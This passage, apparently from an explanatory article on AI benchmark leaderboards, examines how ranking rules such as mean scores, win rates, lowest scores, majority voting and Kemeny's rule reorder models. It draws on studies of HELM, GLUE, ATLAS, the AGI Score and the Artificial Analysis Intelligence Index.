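| 5 to 7 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 8 and 9 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y tie with ten wins each, and Z has seven. Adding W raises Y to 19 wins and X to 16. (The paper gives X 17, an error that doesn't affect the order.) Y gains more because it beats W on all nine tests, while X beats W on six. The results between X and Y don't change.

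Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to mean accuracy, because mean accuracy uses the scores themselves rather than just rankings. Two models' averages depend only on their own results, so adding another model can't reverse their order. The same is true of the lowest-score rule. Both rules instead assume that points are comparable between tests, which Arrow's framework doesn't. Where they aren't, Zhang and Hardt warn, a test with widely spread scores can come close to being a dictator, meaning a test that decides the overall ranking by itself. Normalising by min-max or standard scores doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the order of two models depend on other models again.

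### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that trouble is possible but not how much to expect. Zhang and Hardt measured this on seven leaderboards that average scores and eleven that count wins. They defined diversity as how much the order of models differs between tests, from zero, when every test gives the same order, to one, when the orders look random. They defined sensitivity as the largest shift in the overall ranking that they could produce by making changes they considered irrelevant.

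For leaderboards that count wins, the irrelevant change was adding weaker models. The researchers ranked only the top fifth of models, then searched the other four fifths for the selection that changed this ranking most when added. For leaderboards that average scores, they simulated replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the order of models on that test the same but shrinks the gaps between their scores.

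Sensitivity rose with diversity both among leaderboards that average scores and among those that count wins. When Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by the share of model pairs that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for the averaged leaderboards and 0.61 for those that count wins. When they measured it by the furthest that any one model moved, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. They think the relationship may be weaker among leaderboards that count wins partly because some scores were missing and had to be estimated.

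| Averaged leaderboard | Diversity | Share of pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| First Open LLM Leaderboard (top 100 models) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

These are worst cases, found by a program that searched for the most damaging combination of changes. It is also debatable whether the changes are irrelevant. In the experiments on averages, the program could randomise 99% of a test's answers, sometimes more, which shrinks every gap on that test to a hundredth of its size. In an average, that has the same effect as cutting the test's weight to a hundredth. The results for averages therefore measure how much a ranking depends on the weights of its tests. The dependence is small when the tests mostly agree, as in SuperGLUE, and large when they test different things, as on the Open LLM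 Leaderboard. A broad leaderboard is valuable because its tests vary, but that variety also makes its ranking depend on weights that few leaderboard maintainers defend.

When only the top fifth of models were ranked by win rate, adding weaker models could move some model by at least half the length of the table on more than half of the eleven leaderboards. This is less alarming than it sounds, because seven of the leaderboards came from a suite that tested 26 image generators. The top fifth there was about five models, so half the length of the table is two places, though a drop from first to third still matters to a developer.

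Some link between diversity and sensitivity is unavoidable, since tests that all agree produce the same ranking under any weights. But no existing leaderboard offered a noticeably better trade-off between the two than a straight line drawn from a single test copied many times to a set of random scores.

### Majority voting and cycles

Pairwise majority compares models two at a time and ranks one above the other if it wins on more benchmarks than it loses. Only those two models' results matter, so adding a third can't reverse their order. But the comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. In Zhang and Hardt's example, before W joins, X beats Y on six tests out of nine, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. Each model loses to another, so none can come first. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

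In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found cycles in HELM's results for MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. Within each subject, they treated different measures of the same model as the voters. In formal logic, for instance, they compared three models by accuracy, response time and length of output, counting shorter times and outputs as better.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
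|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A search through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. The Borda count avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of others.

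Kemeny's rule resolves cycles by choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a benchmark puts a pair of models in the opposite order. For X, Y and Z, nine tests and three pairs make 27 comparisons. The ranking X, Y, Z contradicts ten of them, because three tests put Y above X, two put Z above Y and five put Z above X. The next best ranking is Y, Z, X, which contradicts twelve. Kemeny's rule therefore ranks X first and Z last, overriding the narrowest of the three majorities, Z's five-to-four win over X. When there is no cycle or tie, it gives the same ranking as pairwise majority.

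Arrow's theorem applies to Kemeny's rule too. Removing Y reverses the order of X and Z, putting Z first because it beats X on five of the nine tests. The rule also requires much more computation as the number of models grows, because ten models can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, though clever algorithms don't have to check them all.

### When the impossibility does not bite

Arrow's first condition requires a ranking for every possible combination of results. Real results don't vary that freely, and Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns under which pairwise majority meets all the other conditions and never produces a cycle. For two of the patterns, the proofs require an odd number of voters.

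Results are single-peaked if the models can be put in an order, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. On questions about human ageing, three measures each ranked a different model first, but the results were still single-peaked. GPT-4-0613 was in the middle of the order and beat each of the other two models on two of the three measures.

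In a group-separable pattern, any set of models can be split into two groups so that every measure ranks all of one group above all of the other, though measures may disagree about which group ranks higher. This can happen when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest. In the last pattern, near-consensus, any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

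The study checked 83 groups of models with 42 combinations of measures on all 57 subjects, nearly 200,000 cases in total. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. In 46.5% of the pairings of model group and measures, at least one of the three patterns held in every subject.

How often majority voting is consistent depends heavily on what the voters measure. It was consistent in every case with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The accuracy measures differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer, which makes the perfect result less impressive. Majority voting may be much less consistent on a leaderboard whose voters are tests of mathematics, coding and translation. Many of the groups also had only three to five models, and the patterns became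 rarer in larger groups. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets fitted any of the three patterns.

These patterns guarantee a consistent majority ranking, but they aren't required for one, and 40 of those 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking without them. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking first for a consistent ranking, then for a model that beats all the rest. If there is neither, they suggest publishing, instead of a single winner, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, along with the conflicting results inside the group.

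### Two senses of "noncompensatory"

Researchers who build composite indices, including Munda, call pairwise majority and Kemeny's rule noncompensatory, meaning that a large margin on one indicator can't make up for defeats on others. Each indicator contributes a win or a loss, whatever the size of the gap, and its weight sets how many votes it gets. Weights then express importance, which Munda and Nardo complain they fail to do in a weighted average.

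This is weaker than the strict sense that fits the lowest-score rule or a required minimum, because under majority voting one bad result can't make a model lose by itself. Model J beats Model K on three of the four tests, and would still win if it scored zero on the hard test. In this example, the rule only stops K from offsetting its weaknesses, since K's 40-point lead on the hard test can't make up for three losses of 0.3 points each. J's three wins still make up for its one serious weakness. Majority voting lets strengths offset weaknesses according to the number of benchmarks won, while an average does so according to the number of points.

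The Borda count and mean win rate fall between the average and majority voting. They ignore margins in points, but beating ten rivals on one benchmark counts ten times as much as beating one. A model's wide lead over a rival on one benchmark can therefore still make up for several narrow defeats by that rival, if enough other models score between the two.

Adding a heavy penalty for last place would not make any of these rules a safeguard against failure, because they use only the order of the models. Such a rule could penalize a model for coming last with a score of 94 on a saturated test, and reward another for coming first with a score of 5 on a very hard one. Setting a minimum standard requires the actual scores and a decision about how low is too low.

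## How often does the order change when the rule changes?

The examples so far used scores chosen to make the rules disagree. The order may change less on real leaderboards, and anyone can check by taking a published table of scores and ranking the models by several rules.

Stanford CRFM released such a table in September 2025 with HELM Long Context, a leaderboard for models that read very long inputs. It covers 11 models and five tests. In two tests, models answer questions about short passages buried among irrelevant ones. In a third, they answer multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel, and in a fourth, they summarize the plot. In the last, called MRCR, they must repeat the reply to one of several identical requests hidden in a long conversation. CRFM ranked the models by mean score. The win rates and lowest scores below are new calculations from CRFM's scores, with each tie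 counting as half a win.

| Model | Place by mean score | Place by mean win rate | Place by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 (0.588) | 1 (92%) | 1 (0.174) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 (0.530) | 5 (65%) | 4 (0.160) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 (0.527) | 3 (70%) | 6 (0.151) |
| Palmyra X5 | 4 (0.525) | 4 (67%) | 7 (0.146) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 (0.519) | 2 (72%) | 3 (0.161) |
| Nova Premier | 6 (0.500) | 6= (49%) | 8 (0.137) |
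| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 7 (0.497) | 6= (49%) | 5 (0.155) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8 (0.469) | 6= (49%) | 2 (0.171) |
| Nova Lite | 9 (0.404) | 9 (18%) | 10 (0.111) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (0.395) | 10 (12%) | 9 (0.113) |
| Nova Pro | 11 (0.392) | 11 (7%) | 11 (0.099) |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 comes first under all three rules because it has the best score on three tests and the second best on a fourth. The order below it changes considerably. GPT-4.1 mini falls from second by mean to fifth by win rate, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. GPT-4.1 mini leads Maverick by 4 and 9 points on the two passage tests, which in the mean more than offsets its 7-point deficit on the questions about novels. But those two leads give it only five more wins than Maverick, and the deficit gives it five and a half fewer, because several other models score between the two. GPT-4.1 mini also trails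 by less than a point on each of the remaining tests, which barely affects its mean but gives it another three fewer wins.

Llama 4 Scout ranks eighth by mean but second by lowest score. A lowest score means little here, because the tests use such different scales. CRFM graded the summaries by how much of their wording matched a reference summary, and no model scored above 0.176. Summarisation is therefore the lowest score for eight of the 11 models, so the rule mostly ranks them by that one test. Scout has the highest summarisation score, and its lowest score, on MRCR, is only slightly below that. It trails GPT-4.1 mini by 17 points on one of the passage tests, but that gap doesn't affect its ranking by lowest score.

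The geometric mean puts Palmyra X5 second, so the four rules give four different runners-up. Palmyra X5 beats GPT-4.1 mini by only 0.429 to 0.428, and rounding in the published scores could account for the difference.

Some of these reversals mean very little. Each test had only 100 questions, so a model's mean has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 0.015. The models placed second to fifth by mean are all within 0.011 of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably. But Scout's mean is 0.061 below the second-placed model's. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so Scout's rise is due to the change of rule.

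### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Studies of this question usually report a rank correlation, a single number for how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version, written ρ, uses the number of places d that each of n models moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

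Kendall's version, written τ, is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means 5% of the pairs are reversed.

On HELM Long Context, the ranking by mean score has a ρ of 0.91 with the ranking by win rate and 0.67 with the ranking by lowest score. CRFM reports a ρ of 0.90 between its Long Context ranking and the same models' ranking on HELM Capabilities, which uses entirely different tests. Switching to win rates changed the order about as much as replacing all five tests did, and switching to the lowest score changed it much more.

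### Early recalculations of GLUE and SuperGLUE

Shavrina and Malykh were among the first to recalculate AI leaderboards with a different averaging rule. They took the results of four language suites as of May 2021 and replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric and harmonic means. Humans rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. On the other two suites, XTREME and XGLUE, the order stayed the same because the gaps between entries were wider. They concluded that models had still not reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

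That conclusion depends more on which tests are included than on which mean is used. SuperGLUE's official average covers eight tasks, but the paper's geometric and harmonic means also include two diagnostic sets, on which humans beat Microsoft's DeBERTa by about 10 and 6 points. Humans lead over all ten sets of scores even by the plain average, 89.4 to 88.3. DeBERTa leads on the eight official tasks under all three means, and its lead is wider under the geometric and harmonic means.

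| Eight official tasks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 90.3 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Humans | 89.8 | 89.1 | 88.3 |

The stricter means favour DeBERTa because humans have the lowest score on any task, about 67 on multi-sentence reading comprehension. The result for GLUE is doubtful too. On the eight scores that Shavrina and Malykh print for each entry, DeBERTa leads humans by 89.7 to 85.1 under the geometric mean. When Rofin and colleagues recalculated GLUE for 30 systems, the geometric mean ranked the top seven in the same order as the arithmetic mean.

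Voting rules changed the order more. Rofin and colleagues applied eight of them to GLUE, to SuperGLUE with 22 systems, and to VALUE, a suite of video tasks with seven systems. The winner differed from the average's winner under two rules on GLUE, three on VALUE and seven on SuperGLUE, where the count includes ties and one rule that produced no winner. Humans won SuperGLUE outright under three rules. One was plurality, which counts only first places, so an entry with a few outstanding results does well however poor the rest are. On GLUE, plurality moved humans up 13 places to second. The Borda count, a close relative of mean win rate, kept the average's winner on both GLUE and SuperGLUE.

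The study also looked for task weights that would let a system beat or tie every rival in head-to-head comparisons. Such weights existed for ten of the 22 SuperGLUE systems, but no choice of weights could have put any of the other twelve first.

Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations for whole tables, such as a τ of 0.56 between the arithmetic and geometric means on GLUE. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the top seven did not move and the bottom seven hardly changed, because a τ that low would require more than half of the remaining pairs to be reversed. The changes of winner they report are therefore safer evidence than these correlations.

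### Two recent comparisons

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on long inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). It scored each model in three categories: basic operations such as retrieval, applied tasks such as coding, and general questions about long documents. The official ranking uses the harmonic mean of the three scores. The paper also ranked the models by three other rules and compared each ranking with the official one.

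| Rule | ρ, inputs up to 128,000 tokens | Furthest move | ρ, inputs up to 1 million tokens | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 places | 0.997 | 1 place |
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 2 places | 0.999 | 1 place |
| Lowest score | 0.945 | 7 places | 0.988 | 2 places |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the three means is a cautious default and makes no material difference to the ranking. But the experiment could not have shown a very large effect, because each category score is already a plain average, so strengths offset many weaknesses before any of the three means is applied. For example, the applied category averages four abilities, so a model that fails at one can still get a respectable category score.

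The test was harder for *PRISM-VLM*, the benchmark of small image-and-text models, because it applies each rule directly to seven separate scores. Over 42 models, the correlations with its official harmonic ranking were 0.972 for the arithmetic mean, 0.992 for the geometric mean and 0.946 for the lowest score. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first under every rule. But the largest difference between a model's arithmetic and harmonic rankings was ten places. Judging by the published scores, that model was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which came 36th by harmonic mean and about 26th by arithmetic mean. It kept to its correct answers under user pressure only 8% of the time, while its other six scores ranged from 37% to 84%.

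Some leaderboards hardly change. *DashArena* (2026) compared eight models that build interactive data dashboards, and ranking them by average win rate gave the same order as the statistical model it normally uses. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models, whose positions already overlapped. In *FinTrace* (2026), which tested 13 models on financial tasks, replacing the mean of nine measures with the median gave a ranking that agreed with the original at a Kendall's τ of 0.974, which corresponds to one reversed pair out of 78.

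### Close models and uneven models

High correlations and large moves in rank can occur together because models differ much more in overall strength than in their patterns of strengths and weaknesses. In *ATLAS*, the official scores for inputs up to 128,000 tokens run from 33 to 78, with a gap of more than ten points between the 17th and 18th models. Of the 325 pairs of models, 153 have one model on each side of that gap, and none of the four rules reverses any of them. The gap therefore accounts for agreement on almost half of the pairs.

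Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, particularly in the same field. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found τ values of about 0.62 to 0.99 between mathematics benchmarks. Even at the lowest value, two tests rank about four in five pairs of models in the same order. The pattern is weaker across different abilities. In *ATLAS*, the average ρ between abilities was 0.64, but between coding and retrieval it was only 0.07. The choice of rule would affect the order much more on a leaderboard made up of abilities as unrelated as those two.

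A simple approximation shows which models are likely to move. If a model's scores have an arithmetic mean A and a variance V, and their spread is small compared with A, then

harmonic mean ≈ A − V / A

Switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean lowers every model's overall score, and lowers it most for models with uneven scores. Two models change places only if the difference between these reductions is larger than the gap between their arithmetic means. That requires either a small gap or a very uneven model.

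In *ATLAS*, switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean reverses the order of just four pairs of models for inputs up to 128,000 tokens. In one pair, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Gemini-3-Flash-Preview by 72.3 to 72.1 under the arithmetic mean but trails it by 71.6 to 72.0 under the harmonic mean. The other three pairs all involve Kimi-Linear, whose category scores are 63, 48 and 29. Its total falls from 46.9 to 42.4 under the harmonic mean, which puts it behind the other model in each pair.

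Claude Haiku 4.5 moves further in *PRISM-VLM* because its weak score is close to zero, where the harmonic mean penalizes low scores most (and where the approximation no longer holds). In *ATLAS*, no category score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens falls below 29, which helps explain why the choice of mean matters less in that ranking.

The gaps between leading models can be tiny. Lin and Lin describe a comparison in which both models answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and their totals differed by one. That one answer is worth 0.56 points on the test, or 0.06 points in an average over nine tests. *STRABLE* (2026), which compares methods for analysing tables that contain text, includes a proof that the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks shrinks exponentially as the benchmarks grow. The rate depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

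### What a high correlation can hide at the top

People who consult a leaderboard are often choosing among the first few models, and a correlation over the whole table is a poor guide to those places. If the order of the top five of 26 models were reversed and nothing else changed, the correlation between the two rankings would still be 0.986. If one of 42 models dropped ten places and the ten models directly below it each moved up one, the correlation would be 0.991.

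On HELM Long Context, the mean and the win rate have a correlation of 0.91 over all 11 models but only 0.10 among the top five by mean. *ATLAS* shows the same contrast. For inputs up to 128,000 tokens, its harmonic and lowest-score rankings have a correlation of 0.945 over all 26 models but 0.33 within the top ten, where changing the rule reverses the order of 17 of the 45 pairs. GPT-5.2 falls from fourth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.5 rises from tenth to third. Both rules select the same top ten, so either would work for a shortlist of that size. The choice of rule could matter more when picking a winner from that list, although here both rank Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview first.

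Changing the test instead of the rule had a similar result. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranked 12 models on predicting the effects of changes to a company, first on its own benchmark and then on real changes. The correlation was 0.92 and the same five models led both rankings, but the model that came second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes. The models placed fourth to eighth on the real changes scored so closely that small differences were enough to reorder them.

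### Reversals that chance would produce anyway

Rankings also change when the rule stays the same, because a different set of questions or another run would give slightly different scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard. They drew 5,000 random samples of the tasks and ranked all the models on each sample. The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26% of the time. Each leader's likely places ranged from first to sixth.

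This method placed 13 of the 173 models in a leading group whose order the benchmark could not determine. On 12 of the study's 14 benchmarks, the top group contained more than one model. Xu and colleagues used samples of about 268 tasks, which vary more than full sets of 500 would. The real order is therefore probably somewhat more stable than these figures suggest, but a lead of a few tenths of a point would still be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

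Running the same questions again can change the order too. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compared rankings based on one attempt per question with a ranking based on 80 attempts, using problems from three mathematics competitions. Even with the ranking method that agreed best, the average τ was only 0.78, 0.80 and 0.86, so 7% to 11% of the pairs were reversed. In *ATLAS*, for inputs up to 128,000 tokens, changing from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean reversed about 1% of the pairs, and changing to the lowest score reversed about 10%. The models and tests differ, but this rough comparison suggests that the choice between two ordinary means can matter less than chance variation in a single run, while the lowest-score rule can change the order about as much as that variation does.

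How a test is run may affect the order even more than the rule does. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) scored 12 models under 26 configurations, which varied in answer order, prompt format and scoring method. Four of the 12 came first under at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. Those counts are extremes from a search over many settings, so they overstate the effect of one arbitrary change. Still, some configurations changed which model came first, and no change of rule in *PRISM-VLM* did.

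Even when a ranking is stable, the comparison between two particular models can be unreliable. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek used a statistical model that allows for more variation between runs than the usual methods assume. The order of the AI models barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.995, but the usual methods had substantially understated the uncertainty in comparisons between two of them.

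But chance cannot explain every reversal. When *PRISM-VLM* resampled the questions, each model's likely range of ranks was at most three places wide, so chance could not have produced a move of ten places. The two models that moved furthest within the top ten of *ATLAS* are another clear case.

| Inputs up to 128,000 tokens | Basic operations | Applied tasks | Long documents | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
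|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 69.9 ± 1.6 | 69.1 ± 1.7 |

GPT-5.2 leads by 3.8 points when the models are ranked by harmonic mean and trails by 4.9 when they are ranked by lowest score, and the margins of error do not overlap in either case. More test questions would probably not settle which model should rank higher, because the answer depends on whether an 18.9-point lead in basic operations should make up for a 5.3-point deficit in applied tasks.

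## What goes wrong when a rising average is read as progress?

A higher average shows only that a model's gains across the tests add up to more than its losses. If a new model gains 20 points on three of ten tests and loses 5 on each of the other seven, its average rises by 2.5 points, even though it got worse on most of the tests. People who follow averages over months and years can therefore easily mistake a new record for a general improvement in AI.

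A model's mean score can rise without the model improving everywhere, two models with equal means can differ in ability, and a model with a mean near 100 can still have a serious gap. Comparisons over a long period have a further problem because the tests change along with the models.

### A rise of 30 points on the AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that most clinical intelligence tests draw on. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total called the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

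| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Hearing and sound | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
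| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

The rise reflects a real improvement. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one, and no domain score fell. But GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in three of the ten domains, so the 30-point rise in the total doesn't mean it is better at everything. For example, both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn and retain new information, such as a user's preferences or the plot of a story.

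Hendrycks and colleagues publish the domain results beside the total and call the profiles of current models "jagged", with strong results in domains that rely on knowledge and critical deficits in more basic abilities, especially memory storage. They also say the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. The total still lets results in other domains make up for the lack of memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* penalises uneven profiles, which gives GPT-5 a much lower score.

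The equal weights are also open to objection. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritize breadth, but a critic could reply that an inability to learn anything lasting matters more than slow reactions. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the totals would be 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for GPT-5, a rise of 23 points. GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the rise could be anywhere from zero, with all the weight on the three domains that did not change, to 70 points, with all of it on reasoning.

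A total that rose 30 points in two years will not necessarily rise the remaining 43 at the same rate, which would take just under three more years. Ten of the 30 points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks and can gain no more. The three domains that did not change account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Progress in those domains might turn out to be fast, but the past rise in the total is no evidence that it will be.

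Later scores may also be hard to compare with these two. The framework specifies what to test but has no fixed set of questions, and assessors are invited to use the best tests available at the time. Two teams could therefore give the same model different scores.

### When the tests change too

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, one of the most closely watched averages. The current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category counting for 25%.

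| Category | Test | What models have to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows in simulated business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 15% |
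| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks | 15% |
| Science | CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making them up | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% |

Unlike most leaderboards, this one publishes the numbers needed to work out how large a gain on one benchmark offsets a loss on another. A gain of three points on GDP.pdf, or one on Terminal-Bench-Science, offsets a one-point loss on FrontierCode. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, and the index counts 20 Elo points as one percentage point.

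The suite has changed repeatedly. In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced the older tests MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a coding test). The news site The Decoder reported that the top score was then 50 points, compared with 73 in the previous version, and described the new results as less saturated. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed one more test for version 4.1, upgraded three and changed the weights, partly to separate the leading models better. Several more versions followed before version 5 in October.

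A line joining the leading scores would fall from 73 to 50 in January, climb to 63 by August and 66 at the start of September, drop to 53 within days, and reach 58 in October. Nobody is likely to believe the best AI lost 13 points in a week. The rises are more misleading because they look like the progress people expect.

Two models show how much of this comes from the tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison, gives their scores on an outdated version of the index and on the version current on 9 September. The version 5 announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Astra's October score. Fable scored at most 55 in October, because it was not in the top three and the third-placed model scored 55.

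| | Outdated version | Current on 9 September | Version 5, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 55 at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |

Fable 5.1 leads by five points, then ties, then trails by at least two. The highest score in the last column's version of the index was 58, five points above the September tie seven weeks earlier. That rise isn't a reliable measure of progress, because changes to the index raised Astra's own score by four points over the same period.

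Shifting the old scores to match the new ones would not fix the line. The first change of version lowered Fable's score by 13 points and Astra's by 8, so the size of the shift depends on the model used to measure it. Multiplying the old scores by a constant would not work either, because the number of new points that equals one old point varies from model to model. Artificial Analysis reports the gap between a model's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings. Between version 4.3 and version 5, that gap grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

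Claims about gaps between groups of models have the same weakness. The best model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. (Its developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights.) The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which were both new in version 5, but a chart of the overall gap would suggest that open models had suddenly fallen further behind. Open models may well be further behind than the old suite suggested, but the wider gap would then be a correction to the measurement.

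Minor maintenance can change a model's score by more than the gap between first and second place. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer AI models for grading three tests and replaced a fourth test with a corrected version. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The top model in version 5 led by one point.

Raschka, who keeps a dated copy of the index, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The safest remedy is to run all the models on the same version and compare only those scores. This is fair, but it shows little about the differences between older models, which tend to score near zero on tests built for newer ones. Most open-weight models already score below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis sensibly launched a separate Progress Index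 alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

A trend can be unreliable even when the ranking is stable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, and estimated that the adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Zhu then left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the yearly rate moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. A rate of progress depends on the distances between models, which changed even though their order barely did.

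### What replacing saturated tests achieves

Replacing easy tests restores the separation between leading models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the doctoral-level test GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. In version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped three more tests without calling them saturated, but it removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience and cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40. Seven leading models had solved the 30 removed problems on all five attempts.

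GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on CritPt's 40 hard problems and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both can solve the other 30, they would have scored 84% and 78% on the full set. Cutting the easy problems lowers both scores and widens the gap from about 6 points to 11, although neither model has changed. CritPt has a weight of 10% in the index, so Opus 5.5's weaker physics result now lowers its index score relative to Astra's by 1.1 points instead of 0.6.

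Strengths can still make up for that weakness, because the index remains a weighted average. Opus 5.5 scores 59 to Astra's 63 on Terminal-Bench-Science, and 46 to Astra's 42 on FrontierCode. Both tests have a weight of 15%, so the two four-point gaps cancel in the total. Opus 5.5 had the highest total in version 5 but led on only three of the nine tests. Five other models led on the other six, including the open-weight model that was 12 points behind in the total.

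Several of the tests don't let good work within a task make up for a fatal flaw. FrontierCode gives zero to a code change with any flaw that would stop a project's maintainers from accepting it. GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, and AutomationBench gives zero to a model that breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. But Artificial Analysis averages the results over tasks and tests, so a model can make up for the tasks it fails by passing others.

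### Equal scores and unequal work

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks in a way that avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on one scale for comparing models over time. It does not average their scores. It estimates a latent ability, a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that would explain the scores a model gets. In the usual form of such a statistical model,

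expected score = 100 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the AI model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the published scores together.

When a is 1 and a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50. One more unit of ability raises the expected score to 73, two units to 88, three to 95 and four to 98. The gain from 95 to 98 therefore represents the same increase in ability as the gain from 73 to 88, but a plain average counts it as only a fifth as large. The method can also compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer way of fitting the index that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

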